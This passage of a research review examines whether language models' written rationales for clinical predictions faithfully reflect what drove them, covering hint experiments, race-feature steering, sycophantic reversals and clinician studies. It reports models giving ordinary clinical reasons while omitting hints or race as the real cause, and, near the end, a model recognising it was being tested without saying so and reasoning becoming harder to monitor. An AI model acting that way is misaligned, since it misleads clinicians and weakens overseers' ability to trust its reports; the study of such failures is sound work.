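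Even 50 runs give a noisy estimate of a small effect, so Matton and colleagues use a hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as symptoms or clinical tests, tend to have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. If most symptoms have little effect, the model pulls a large estimate for one symptom towards zero. A single question has too few concepts to give a reliable correlation, so a second hierarchical model combines the correlations from all the questions.

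They tested three models on 30 MedQA questions that describe a patient:

| Model | Faithfulness score | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The scores are probably all above zero, so the explanations contain some information about what influenced the answers. The intervals are too wide to rank the models. All three models scored 0.95 on five non-medical questions with obvious answers, such as who stayed in a car when the text says who stayed in the driver's seat. The method can therefore detect faithful explanations.

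In one medical question, Claude had to choose the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused food. Its explanations always cited her vital signs (an effect of 0.07) and nearly always her refusal of treatment (0.10). They never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its choice (0.32).

This example assumes that GPT-4o removed only the description of the patient as alert and oriented. The same sentence in the question also says she is anorexic. If GPT-4o removed or weakened that detail too, part of the measured effect comes from the anorexia. Matton and colleagues report that the edits were generally good but sometimes contained errors, and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

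### Changing the prompt and the training

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, used this method to study whether prompts affect faithfulness. They tested 20 MedQA questions, with 25 runs of each version, on two sizes of Llama 3 and on GPT-4.1-mini, which is TrajOnco's default model. One of their prompts asked for the answer first and the explanation afterwards, as TrajOnco does:

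| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first, no worked examples | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning first, 3 examples | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning first, 10 examples | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Answer first, 3 examples | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Asking for the answer before the reasoning gave GPT-4.1-mini its lowest score and Llama 8B its highest. McMillan and colleagues conclude that prompts strongly influence faithfulness and recommend treating them as a safety control. Their data are too imprecise to support this. GPT-4.1-mini's intervals overlap widely, running from −0.24 to 0.35 for the answer-first prompt and from −0.06 to 0.52 for the comparable reasoning-first prompt. A question-by-question comparison of the two prompts could have been more precise, but they don't report one.

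Models scored higher with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. Llama 70B scored 0.22 with it and 0.08 without it, and Llama 8B scored 0.29 with it and 0.02 without it. The intervals for these scores also overlap, and McMillan and colleagues point out that tuned models may score higher only because they write clearer explanations, which are easier for another model to grade.

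The paper also identifies a flaw in the score. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and the explanations cite them 80%, 90% and 100% of the time. The correlation is 1, even though the explanations present all three as important and none of them made any real difference. The score is also unreliable when a model almost never changes its answer, because the measured effects are then mostly noise. This may partly explain why more accurate models tended to score lower in this study when they had no worked examples.

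*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports a larger difference in models that look up medical evidence before answering. Replacing the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points in a version rewarded during training only for correct answers, and by 17 points in a version also rewarded for using evidence faithfully. The first version largely ignored the evidence it retrieved. Training therefore partly determines how much a model depends on the evidence it is given, so findings about one model may not apply to its successor.

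### From exam questions to risk transitions

The percentages from these studies are a poor guide to how often a cited fact would matter in a patient's record. An exam question is short, and its writer chose most of the facts to lead to one answer. A model trained on the question may also give a memorized answer after the decisive clue is removed. Private patient records don't have that problem, so removing a fact from one might have a larger effect. But long records often repeat a diagnosis, which would reduce the effect of removing one mention.

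The outputs also differ. Once a model has identified the syndrome of the boy with silver hair, it is unlikely to choose another option, but a patient on the border between moderate and high risk could change level because of a single entry or chance. The damage and rescue rates require a correct answer, which exam questions have. There is no answer key for whether the 66-year-old smoker should have been at moderate risk in December 2024, and whether she later has cancer doesn't determine whether that level was right. For a transition, it is still possible to measure causal density and the relationship between a fact's effect and how often the rationales cite it.

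The hint experiment has the closest counterpart in TrajOnco, where the risk level that a worker inherits acts as a suggested answer. The inherited level would probably have less influence than the hint did, because nobody tells the worker that it is correct. But Afolabi and colleagues' results suggest that a worker could still keep a patient at high risk mainly because the previous worker did, and then explain the level in purely clinical terms, such as the condition of her lungs.

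Matton and colleagues' design is the best of these to adapt, but it requires many runs. They collected 17,200 answers from each model for only 30 questions, or about 570 per question. Testing 40 events from one segment of a patient's record at 50 runs each would take 2,050 worker runs, including those on the unedited record, and each run could involve up to 16,000 tokens. An experimenter could reduce the number of runs by testing only the events that the rationale cites and a similar number of equally alarming events that it doesn't cite. If the cited events had no larger effect on the level than the others, the rationale would tell a doctor little about why the level had changed.

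## Influences that the stated reason leaves out

Testing every event in a record requires querying the model many times. An experimenter can make fewer queries by choosing one possible influence in advance, ideally one that should not affect the risk level and that a rationale is unlikely to cite. The experimenter adds or changes it, confirms that the output changes, and checks whether the explanations mention it. Turpin and colleagues used this design with a run of "(A)" answers, and Afolabi and colleagues used it with planted hints.

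### What an omission shows

Suppose an experimenter suspects that the length of the 66-year-old smoker's record influences the risk level the model gives her. The experimenter adds 40 physiotherapy visits to a copy of the record and runs the model 100 times on each version. In this invented example, the model raises her risk level in 60 runs on the original and 80 on the longer copy, and none of the 80 rationales mentions the extra visits or the length of the record.

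At most 60 of those 80 upgrades would have happened anyway, so at least 20 depended on the extra visits, and their rationales left out something that had made the difference. If p₀ is the share of runs that upgrade on the original, p₁ the share on the altered copy, and m the share of the upgrades on the altered copy whose rationales give the factor as a reason, then

```
share of upgrades with an omitted influence ≥ (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ − m
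```

Here that is 20/80 − 0, or 25%. The experimenter can't tell which 20 rationales they are. With 100 runs of each version, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference is about 8 to 32 points.

Leaving a factor out of a rationale is a flaw only if that factor affected the risk level. The experimenter also has to distinguish mentioning a factor from giving it as a reason. A rationale that begins "66-year-old white woman who smokes" mentions the patient's race but doesn't give it as a reason for her risk level.

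Some factors missing from rationales are medically relevant. A patient's sex, for example, is a legitimate reason to consider some diseases more likely. Omitting it still makes the explanation incomplete, but this would matter less to a doctor than if the model had responded to the length of the file without saying so.

### When the user expresses doubt

*A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested how a sceptical user influences language models. It used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The researchers asked the models to explain predictions of whether patients would die in hospital and to say whether they agreed with each prediction. They then responded to the model's answer with a simple expression of doubt.

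Models trained mainly to follow instructions often reversed their position when a follow-up message expressed doubt, even though it added no information about the patient. Models trained to reason at length also reversed, but less often. A doctor who asks "Are you sure?" to check an explanation may therefore change the answer by asking. An experimenter could separate the effect of doubt from variation between runs by sending a neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, and subtracting the reversals it produces.

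The pilot also found that the models relied heavily on the prediction they had to explain, more than on whether the patient had died, and it concludes that this makes the explanations less faithful. Relying on the prediction isn't unfaithful in itself, since the model's task is to explain it, but it makes the model's agreement poor evidence that the prediction is right. If the model presents that agreement as its own assessment of the patient's condition, it leaves out the main reason for agreeing.

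Newer models also differ widely in how they respond to pressure from patients. *MedPRESS* (2026) tests them in five-turn conversations in which a patient pushes for something unsafe. When patients demanded medication, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 77.5% for safe answers, Llama 3.1 70B scored 33.7%, and the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 15.8%. These scores measure the safety of the advice, so they don't show whether the explanations for unsafe advice mentioned the patient's pressure.

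### Seven kinds of misleading hint

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tested hints on a larger scale. They used 1,804 multiple-choice medical questions, most of them written with a language model from Chinese textbooks and licensing exams and then checked by hand. They added seven kinds of hint to each question:

| Hint | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Guideline | A suggestion that clinical guidelines favour one option |
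| User suggestion | A user's opinion that one option is right |
| Highlighting | Formatting that makes one option stand out |
| Questionable source | A clue from a vague or unreliable source |
| Structured hint | Structured text, such as metadata, that implies an answer |
| Evaluation context | A scoring scheme or set-up that favours one option |
| Earlier response | A reference to the model's own earlier answer, which encourages it to be consistent |

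Each hint came in two versions that pointed to different options. Including the version without a hint, each question had 15 prompts, and seven models gave about 189,000 answers in total. Another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint, and people checked some of its judgements.

GPT-4o was the most accurate model, answering 82.8% of the unhinted questions correctly, but it scored only 20% to 30% for acknowledging hints. QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model from Alibaba, had the lowest accuracy, at 78.2%, but scored up to 84% for acknowledging hints. OpenAI's o4-mini-high resisted the hints well but often declined to show its reasoning, so Ji and colleagues could not score it for acknowledgement.

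The exact meaning of these acknowledgement scores is uncertain. The paper prints two definitions:

```
sycophancy   = share of hinted prompts on which the model switched to the hinted answer
faithfulness = share of hinted prompts on which it switched and acknowledged the hint
```

Under these definitions, a model that follows 20 hints out of 100 and acknowledges all 20 would score only 20% for faithfulness, and a model that resists every hint would score zero. QwQ-32B could have reached 84% only by following at least 84% of one type of hint, yet Ji and colleagues describe its resistance as above average. They probably divided instead by the number of answers that switched, in which case GPT-4o acknowledged 20% to 30% of the hints it followed.

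The distinction matters most for the earlier-response hint, which most resembles the risk level that a TrajOnco worker inherits. Ji and colleagues found that this hint rarely changed the final answer but reduced the average faithfulness score to below 10%, and they concluded that it makes the reasoning much less open. Under the printed definition, any hint that rarely changes an answer must score low. If they instead divided by the number of switched answers, the score is based on relatively few cases. The inherited level in TrajOnco may change the answer more often than this hint did, because the models that Zeng and Zhang tested relied heavily on the estimates they inherited.

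Ji and colleagues also compared how openly models acknowledged hints with how well they resisted them. On the 500 questions from a public exam collection, the correlation between the two scores was −0.72, meaning that models that resisted hints better tended to acknowledge them less. Ji and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, as showing that the most easily swayed models were also the least faithful. The printed definitions of the scores would tend to produce a negative correlation by arithmetic, because a model that follows few hints has few to acknowledge. On the other questions, the correlation was −0.03. With only six models, even the larger correlation could be due to chance.

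### Looking inside the model

Race and sex are more worrying influences than a highlighted answer, because they are in real records and a change in either could affect a patient's care. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues found that editing a patient's recorded gender or ethnicity could flip predictions, but they did not ask for reasons. Two other studies collected explanations, and changed the patient's race or gender inside the model instead of in the text.

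Four terms are needed to follow these experiments:

- Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it reads text.
- A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as the patient's race, from the activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at a time and each ideally represents one recognisable concept.
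- An activation intervention changes some of these numbers while the model is running, to see whether the output changes.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about race. It takes an intervention to show that the information affects the answer.

### A feature that made patients seem belligerent

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used all of these tools on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They ran hospital discharge summaries through each model and trained a probe to find the features that best predicted whether the patient was Black or white. The most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

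They then gave the models short accounts of 500 hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and then give its reasoning. Ahsan and Wallace asked once normally and once with the feature turned up:

```
z′ = z + α × z_max     (for the chosen feature only)
h′ = W z′ + b
```

Here z is the feature's normal value, z_max is the value of the most active feature, and α sets the strength of the change. W and b convert the full set of features back into activations, h′, which the model uses for the rest of its computation. For comparison, the researchers made the same change to features associated with white patients.

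| Feature turned up | Change in "yes" answers, smaller model | Change in "yes" answers, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with Black patients | +51 points | +80 points |
| Associated with white patients | −1 point | +9 points |

A search for race-related terms found none in either model's reasoning. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer from no to yes and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. The omission formula gives a minimum for how common such explanations were. Since p₁ can't be more than 1, a rise of 80 points with no acknowledgements means that at least 80% of the larger model's "yes" answers depended on the intervention. For the smaller model, the minimum is 51%.

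The model wrote its reasoning after the answer, as a TrajOnco worker does, although Ahsan and Wallace call it a chain of thought. The explanations therefore closely match TrajOnco's rationales in form. They gave ordinary clinical reasons for an answer that the experimenters had produced by other means.

The size of the effect is weaker evidence of how strongly race affects ordinary predictions. Ahsan and Wallace chose α using 100 other patients, with a rule that favoured strengths producing more "yes" answers as long as the text remained fluent. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so turning it up may have introduced the idea of violence directly, although they describe the experiment as changing only the patient's race. Turning it up did convey race, since the smaller model then described every patient as Black and the larger one described 78% of them as Black.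 But some of the rise in predicted belligerence may have come from the feature's other associations.

### Smaller effects from race in the text

The effects were much smaller when Ahsan and Wallace simply inserted the patient's race into the text. They asked whether patients' notes showed a risk of three conditions, and whether patients in another set of cases should receive pain medication. They measured the difference between Black and white versions of the same patient in log-odds, which are hard to interpret directly. The last column below converts them into the probability of a "yes" for a Black patient if the probability for an otherwise identical white patient were 50%:

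| Question | Gemma 2 model | Difference in log-odds | "Yes" for a Black patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Smaller | +0.15 | 54% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Smaller | +0.18 | 54% |
| Uterine fibroids | Larger | +0.51 | 62% |
| Pain medication | Smaller | +0.17 | 54% |
| Pain medication | Larger | −0.20 | 45% |

All five differences were statistically significant, but they don't form a single pattern. The larger model was less likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients, and the smaller one was more likely to. Fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common among Black women, so some doctors might defend those two differences. Ahsan and Wallace object that the task was to judge each patient from her own history, and that if a model uses race, its explanation should mention it. They checked explanations for mentions of race only in the belligerence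 experiment.

They also tried to remove the differences by switching off seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The models' preference for "yes" over "no" changed by at most 2.9%, and in three of the five tasks the gap between Black and white patients stayed the same. Adding an instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the gap significantly in four tasks, but in the cocaine task it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for white patients.

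Switching off a single feature had worked much better in a simpler task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black, and switching off the feature reduced this to 46%. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race is spread more widely through the activations and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, race could influence an upgrade in a patient's risk level even when the "race feature" is inactive.

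### Gender, race and the risk of depression

Earlier in 2025, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues used a different intervention in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They studied OLMo, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model, using activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another. To make the model treat a patient as male, for example, they ran "The patient is Male" through it, saved the activations for the last word, and inserted them while the model processed the patient's notes.

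To find where the model represents gender, the researchers first had it invent patients with particular diseases. Patching gender at a single middle layer, at twice the normal strength or more, changed all the invented patients with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis from women to men. Patching race was less effective and worked better across several neighbouring layers together, so race seems to be less localised than gender.

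Then they took accounts of 1,000 hospital stays of women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" with neutral ones, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model predicted a risk 3.5 percentage points more often when they patched in "female" than when they patched in "male". In a similar test for race, it predicted a risk 8.25 points more often for "Black" than for "white". These figures are averages over four wordings of the question, with uncertainties of 2.2 points for gender and 5.8 for race. Stating the patient's gender or race in the text gave differences of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race, so the two methods agreed closely for gender.

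Some of the published explanations cite grounds other than gender or race. With "female" patched in, one explanation cited the patient's anxiety, alcohol withdrawal and eviction from her apartment, and with "Black" patched in, another cited the patient's anxiety and interest in alternative medicine. These excerpts show what an omission can look like, but Ahsan and colleagues did not count how many explanations gave gender or race as a reason. The belligerence experiment is therefore better evidence of omission, although the depression experiment probably gives a more realistic idea of the effect's size.

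A diagnosis test produced still smaller differences. The researchers had the model rank possible diagnoses 500 times for one patient with a cough and breathing problems, and patching the gender moved the correct diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places. In a second case, patching the race moved it by 0.08 places. Both differences were statistically significant, but two patients are too few for a general conclusion. None of these experiments varied insurance status, which US hospitals often record and which is another plausible influence.

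### Indirect cues

Deleting a patient's race from the text may not remove its influence. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using sentences from clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or only implied it, for instance by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. The models associated direct and indirect mentions with different words. For Black patients, they associated direct mentions with words such as "African" and indirect ones with places such as Haiti and the Caribbean.

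Hu and colleagues then reversed the effect of individual neurons, the basic units of the network, that seemed to represent race. This changed some of the models' biased predictions, but a substantial part of the bias remained. Ahsan and Wallace used different models and a different method, and got a similar result when they switched off features in realistic tasks. These results make it unlikely that a developer could rule out an unstated influence of race by monitoring a handful of neurons or features.

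The way a patient writes can also be a cue. *The Medium is the Message* (2025) tests whether nine non-clinical changes to patients' messages, chosen to represent six vulnerable groups, affect the treatment models recommend. An experimenter could use the same changes to look for omissions in the model's stated reasons by asking it to justify each recommendation. TrajOnco doesn't take messages or doctors' notes as input, so such cues matter less for it, but its records do include race and ethnicity.

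### Translating activations into text

The probes and features above can reveal an influence only if the experimenter already suspects it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic describe a tool that could suggest influences the experimenter hasn't considered. One copy of a language model describes activations in words, and a second copy reconstructs the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

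A description has to contain information about the activations for them to be reconstructed from it, a requirement that a rationale doesn't have to meet. But the training rewards only the reconstruction, and not directly whether descriptions are true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative as training went on. They could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model had inferred it from context. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

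Such tools are becoming more important because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards building tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating models' internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors that build on it, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

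Researchers have not yet used any of these tools to study a clinical risk transition. In the experiments on belligerence and depression, the model answered a single question about each patient, with no earlier risk level to start from and no change of level to explain. It would be hard to start with TrajOnco's default model, GPT-4.1-mini, because it runs on OpenAI's servers and outsiders can't inspect its activations. The same kind of test is possible with MedGemma, the model used in *Traj-CoA*, because its weights are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also released their training code and finished translators for several popular open models.

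An experimenter could save a worker's activations after its trend analysis, just before it writes the level, and translate them into text. If the text mentioned the long record or the level inherited from the previous worker, that would be a reason to investigate, because the rationale would probably mention neither. The text would show at most that the information was present in the activations. To find out whether the information had raised the patient's level, the experimenter would still have to change it, either in the worker's input or in the activations, and run the worker again.

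## How convincing reasons are judged and how clinicians respond to them

Experiments on a model's input or activations can reveal whether a rationale is faithful, but a doctor sees only the text and has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers mainly measure plausibility, or how believable the text is, by comparing the model's reasons with evidence that experts have marked in the record or by asking people to rate the reasons on a rubric. A few studies also measure how explanations change people's decisions.

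### Overlap with evidence marked by experts

Hospitals label each stay with standard diagnosis codes, which they use for billing and auditing. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, tested how well different methods find the passages that justify each code. An annotator with a medical degree read 150 discharge summaries and highlighted every passage that supported one of the patient's codes. The researchers then scored each method by its overlap with the highlights:

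```
precision = shared words / words the method selected
recall    = shared words / words the annotator marked
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If the annotator marks ten words and a method selects eight, including six of the annotator's ten, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 67%. The researchers compared three kinds of rationale: passages that language models picked out when given a code, medical terms in the text that an existing dataset linked to codes, and the 200 words with the highest attention weights in three specialised coding models (PLM-ICD, LAAT and CAML). Attention weights are numbers that control how much each word counts towards a code.

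| Source of the rationale | F1 for words, anywhere in the summary | F1 for whole passages, exact position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 37.3 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Linked medical terms | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| LAAT attention | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| CAML attention | 6.5 | 0.1 |

Gemini's scores look low, but people also disagree about what counts as evidence. When another annotator marked some of the codes in 13 summaries, the F1 between the two annotators was only 53 for words and 32 for passages. Some of the highlights are also questionable. The published examples for a code meaning long-term use of anticoagulants include aspirin and clopidogrel, which are antiplatelet drugs, so a model would lose points for correctly leaving them out.

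Li and colleagues also tested faithfulness by erasing first everything except the words with the most attention, and then only those words. With 200 words left, or 11% to 16% of the text, PLM-ICD lost about 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. The model thus kept most of its performance using words that hardly overlapped with those a person would cite. A rationale can evidently reflect a model fairly well and still look wrong to an expert.

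The study tested faithfulness only for the attention-based rationales, so it can't show whether the three kinds of rationale rank in the same order on faithfulness and plausibility. Among the three coding models, CAML had the lowest word overlap and usually did worst when given only the words it had chosen. The order of LAAT and PLM-ICD depended on the measure, and their overlap scores differ by less than two points.

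Faithfulness is not well defined for Gemini here because it had no decision of its own to explain. The researchers gave it a code that the hospital had already assigned and asked for related passages. Gemini's rationales were the most plausible in the study, and they became more plausible when the prompt included passages the annotator had marked in five other summaries. These examples made its highlighting more like the annotator's without changing the codes. For high blood pressure, its F1 for words in the exact position rose from 27 to 54.

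### Ratings from two clinicians

Overlap can be used to score highlighted passages but not a paragraph of argument, which people usually rate on a rubric. Jang and colleagues used such a rubric for TRIAGE, their model that writes the case for survival and the case for death before it estimates an intensive-care patient's risk.

TRIAGE uses a two-sided format because ordinary reasoning produced risk estimates that staff can't use to decide whom to see first. Models tended to argue for one outcome, state a verdict and then assign nearly all the probability to the matching answer. Across 3,228 patients, the lowest probability that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b assigned to its answer was 0.9998. In TRIAGE, the model gives a one-token answer right after the two cases, without first stating a verdict, and the probability of that token is the risk.

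The resulting risks are much better calibrated. Risks are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk die. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates across groups of patients with similar predictions. Over five datasets, four about death and one about sepsis, this error averaged 0.239 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.038 for TRIAGE.

Most of this gain came with reinforcement learning, which rewarded TRIAGE for separating patients who had the outcome from those who didn't. Arguing both sides accounts for less of it, because TRIAGE already did that after the initial stage of training, on examples written by a stronger model, and its error was still 0.180. The change in the mix of patients probably helped too. The initial stage used equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, which tends to make a model overestimate risk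 when only 4% to 18% of patients have the outcome. Reinforcement learning restored the true proportions.

Two clinicians read four rationales for each of 30 intensive-care stays and scored them from 1 to 5 for consistency, correctness and helpfulness. A consistent rationale fitted the model's prediction and didn't contradict itself, a correct one was medically valid, and a helpful one was useful for clinical decisions.

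| Rationale | Consistency | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.72 | 4.60 | 4.73 |
| TRIAGE, both outcomes | 4.55 | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| TRIAGE, one outcome only | 4.43 | 4.32 | 3.93 |
| List of influential measurements | 3.28 | 3.43 | 2.48 |

The clinicians found the two-sided rationales more helpful than the one-sided ones, but about equally correct. Jang and colleagues suggest that a clinician checking a prediction needs to know which findings count against it. That is plausible, but only one of the two clinicians clearly preferred the two-sided rationales.

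GPT-5.1's rationales got the highest ratings, but it scored 49.3 against TRIAGE's 59.0 on a measure of how well a model picks out the minority of patients who die. A doctor who chose between the two systems by reading their rationales could easily choose the less accurate one.

The rationale most directly linked to a calculation received the lowest ratings. It listed the measurements that had most influenced a separate prediction model, according to integrated gradients, a method that, like SHAP, divides a prediction among its inputs. In a larger comparison, three judge models scored rationales out of 10 with IDEA, the instrument for students' admission notes. The lists' average score rose from 3.96 to 6.68 when GPT-5.1 rewrote them as clinical trends, although neither the predictions nor the calculated influences had changed.

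The ratings of correctness are also unreliable. Agreement between the clinicians, where 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for helpfulness but only 0.11 for correctness, partly because one of them gave 87.5% of the rationales full marks. The rubric also has no criterion for faithfulness, and a rationale can get a 5 for consistency simply by arguing for whatever the model predicted. The evidence that TRIAGE's rationales reflect its predictions comes instead from deleting the measurements the rationales cite.

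### What explanations did to skin diagnoses

People's ratings of an explanation may not reflect how they act on it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how explanations affected decisions in two large experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

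In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw the prediction and confidence of an image classifier, which was right for 10 of the 12. Depending on the group, they also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, similar images with the same diagnosis, a written explanation by OpenAI's GPT-4V, or nothing more. GPT-4V only explained the predictions afterwards and had no part in making them.

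Without help, people were right 69.7% of the time, and with it 75.8%. The averages hide opposite effects, shown here as changes in accuracy in percentage points:

| Shown with the prediction | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation did the most good when the classifier was right and the most harm when it was wrong. It made people follow the classifier more without helping them tell good predictions from bad ones. Whether it is worth showing therefore depends on how often the classifier is right. Compared with the bare prediction:

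```
extra gain when right = 13.4 − 8.6  = 4.8 points
extra loss when wrong = 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points
break-even accuracy   = 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 58%
```

If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would do more harm than good for any classifier that was right less than about 58% of the time. This figure is rough because the evidence for the extra loss is only moderately strong (p = 0.035).

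GPT-4V seldom invented features. It more often described ambiguous ones in a way that suited the classifier's prediction. For example, when the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Checking claims one at a time would miss most of this, because the features were at least partly there.

### Were the doctors really resistant?

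In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, with up to three guesses. The classifier was correct about 79% of the time. Without help, the physicians' first guess was correct for only 11.5% of the images. With the classifier, their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points if they saw only the prediction and by 17.7 if they also read an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

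Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the classifier's errors. This is weak evidence of resilience, because the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5% and could not fall much. A physician who swaps one wrong diagnosis for the classifier's wrong diagnosis has been misled, but their accuracy stays the same. Counting how often physicians switched to the classifier's wrong answer would have been a better test.

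Better evidence that expertise matters is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the classifier more than the physicians did. With the written explanations, physicians' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 when they had no AI.

Some physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's, while others saw the classifier's from the start. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share who were right only when the classifier was right was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the classifier's diagnosis first. Xu, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

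In Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author, Orson Xu, explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. If he is right, the findings are less reassuring for a system like TrajOnco. A doctor who reads a rationale because the record is too long has not yet formed an opinion, so she may be in much the same position as a layperson for this patient, even if she knows a great deal about lung cancer.

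An earlier study, in which clinicians were more accurate to begin with, found that AI can mislead them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy without AI was 73%. Predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced it by 11.3 points. When those predictions came with heat maps of the chest X-rays, which could have exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant areas, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement was not statistically significant. With a normal model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them.

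Neither study compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. In the skin experiments, the heat maps came from the classifier's computation, unlike the written text. When the classifier was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell less with the heat maps than with the text. But a heat map is also harder to interpret than a paragraph, so this difference may be unrelated to faithfulness. Laypeople might not notice whether an explanation is faithful, since those in Afolabi and colleagues' study trusted more and less accurate models almost equally.

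### Should doctors see a reason that may be unfaithful?

Some researchers would not show an unfaithful reason as an explanation. On this view, a false reason will lead a doctor to trust the risk level in the wrong cases. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about a judge who acts on a convincing but false explanation of a prediction suggests a similar position. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models has put too much emphasis on plausibility, although it accepts that plausible explanations are desirable when someone uses a model to learn a subject.

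Others reply that a reason can be useful whatever caused the score. If the stated reasons are that the 66-year-old smokes and has had a cough since October, her doctor can check both in her record and consider a scan. Both facts deserve the doctor's attention even if the model raised the risk level because the record was long. *From Plausible to Actionable* develops this idea by proposing that people evaluate a model's reasons as arguments. It suggests that a medical system could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

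However, the paper also maintains that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that explanations must be useful in addition to being faithful. These positions are hard to reconcile if every reason is an explanation of a score, but they are consistent if one separates two uses of the same sentence. A doctor who uses the rationale only to decide where to look, and then checks the smoking entry, is relying on the record. If she instead concludes "moderate, because the patient smokes", she is relying on the rationale's account of the model and needs it to be faithful.

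The two views ask different things of a developer:

| | To present a reason as the cause of the level | To present a reason as something to check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Altering the cited facts changes the level by more than rerun variation | Clinicians make better decisions with the reasons than without them |
| Content | The facts that moved the level, including awkward ones such as record length | Dated entries for and against a higher level, with gaps in the record |
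| If the evidence is missing | Show the level without an explanation | Leave the reasons out |

The right-hand column draws on the paper's own suggestions, including experiments on accuracy, calibration, time and workload, and an automatic check on the text before anyone sees it. These are demanding too, since a rationale doesn't become useful just because a developer stops calling it an explanation. In the layperson experiment, for example, reasons raised average accuracy but made the errors worse.

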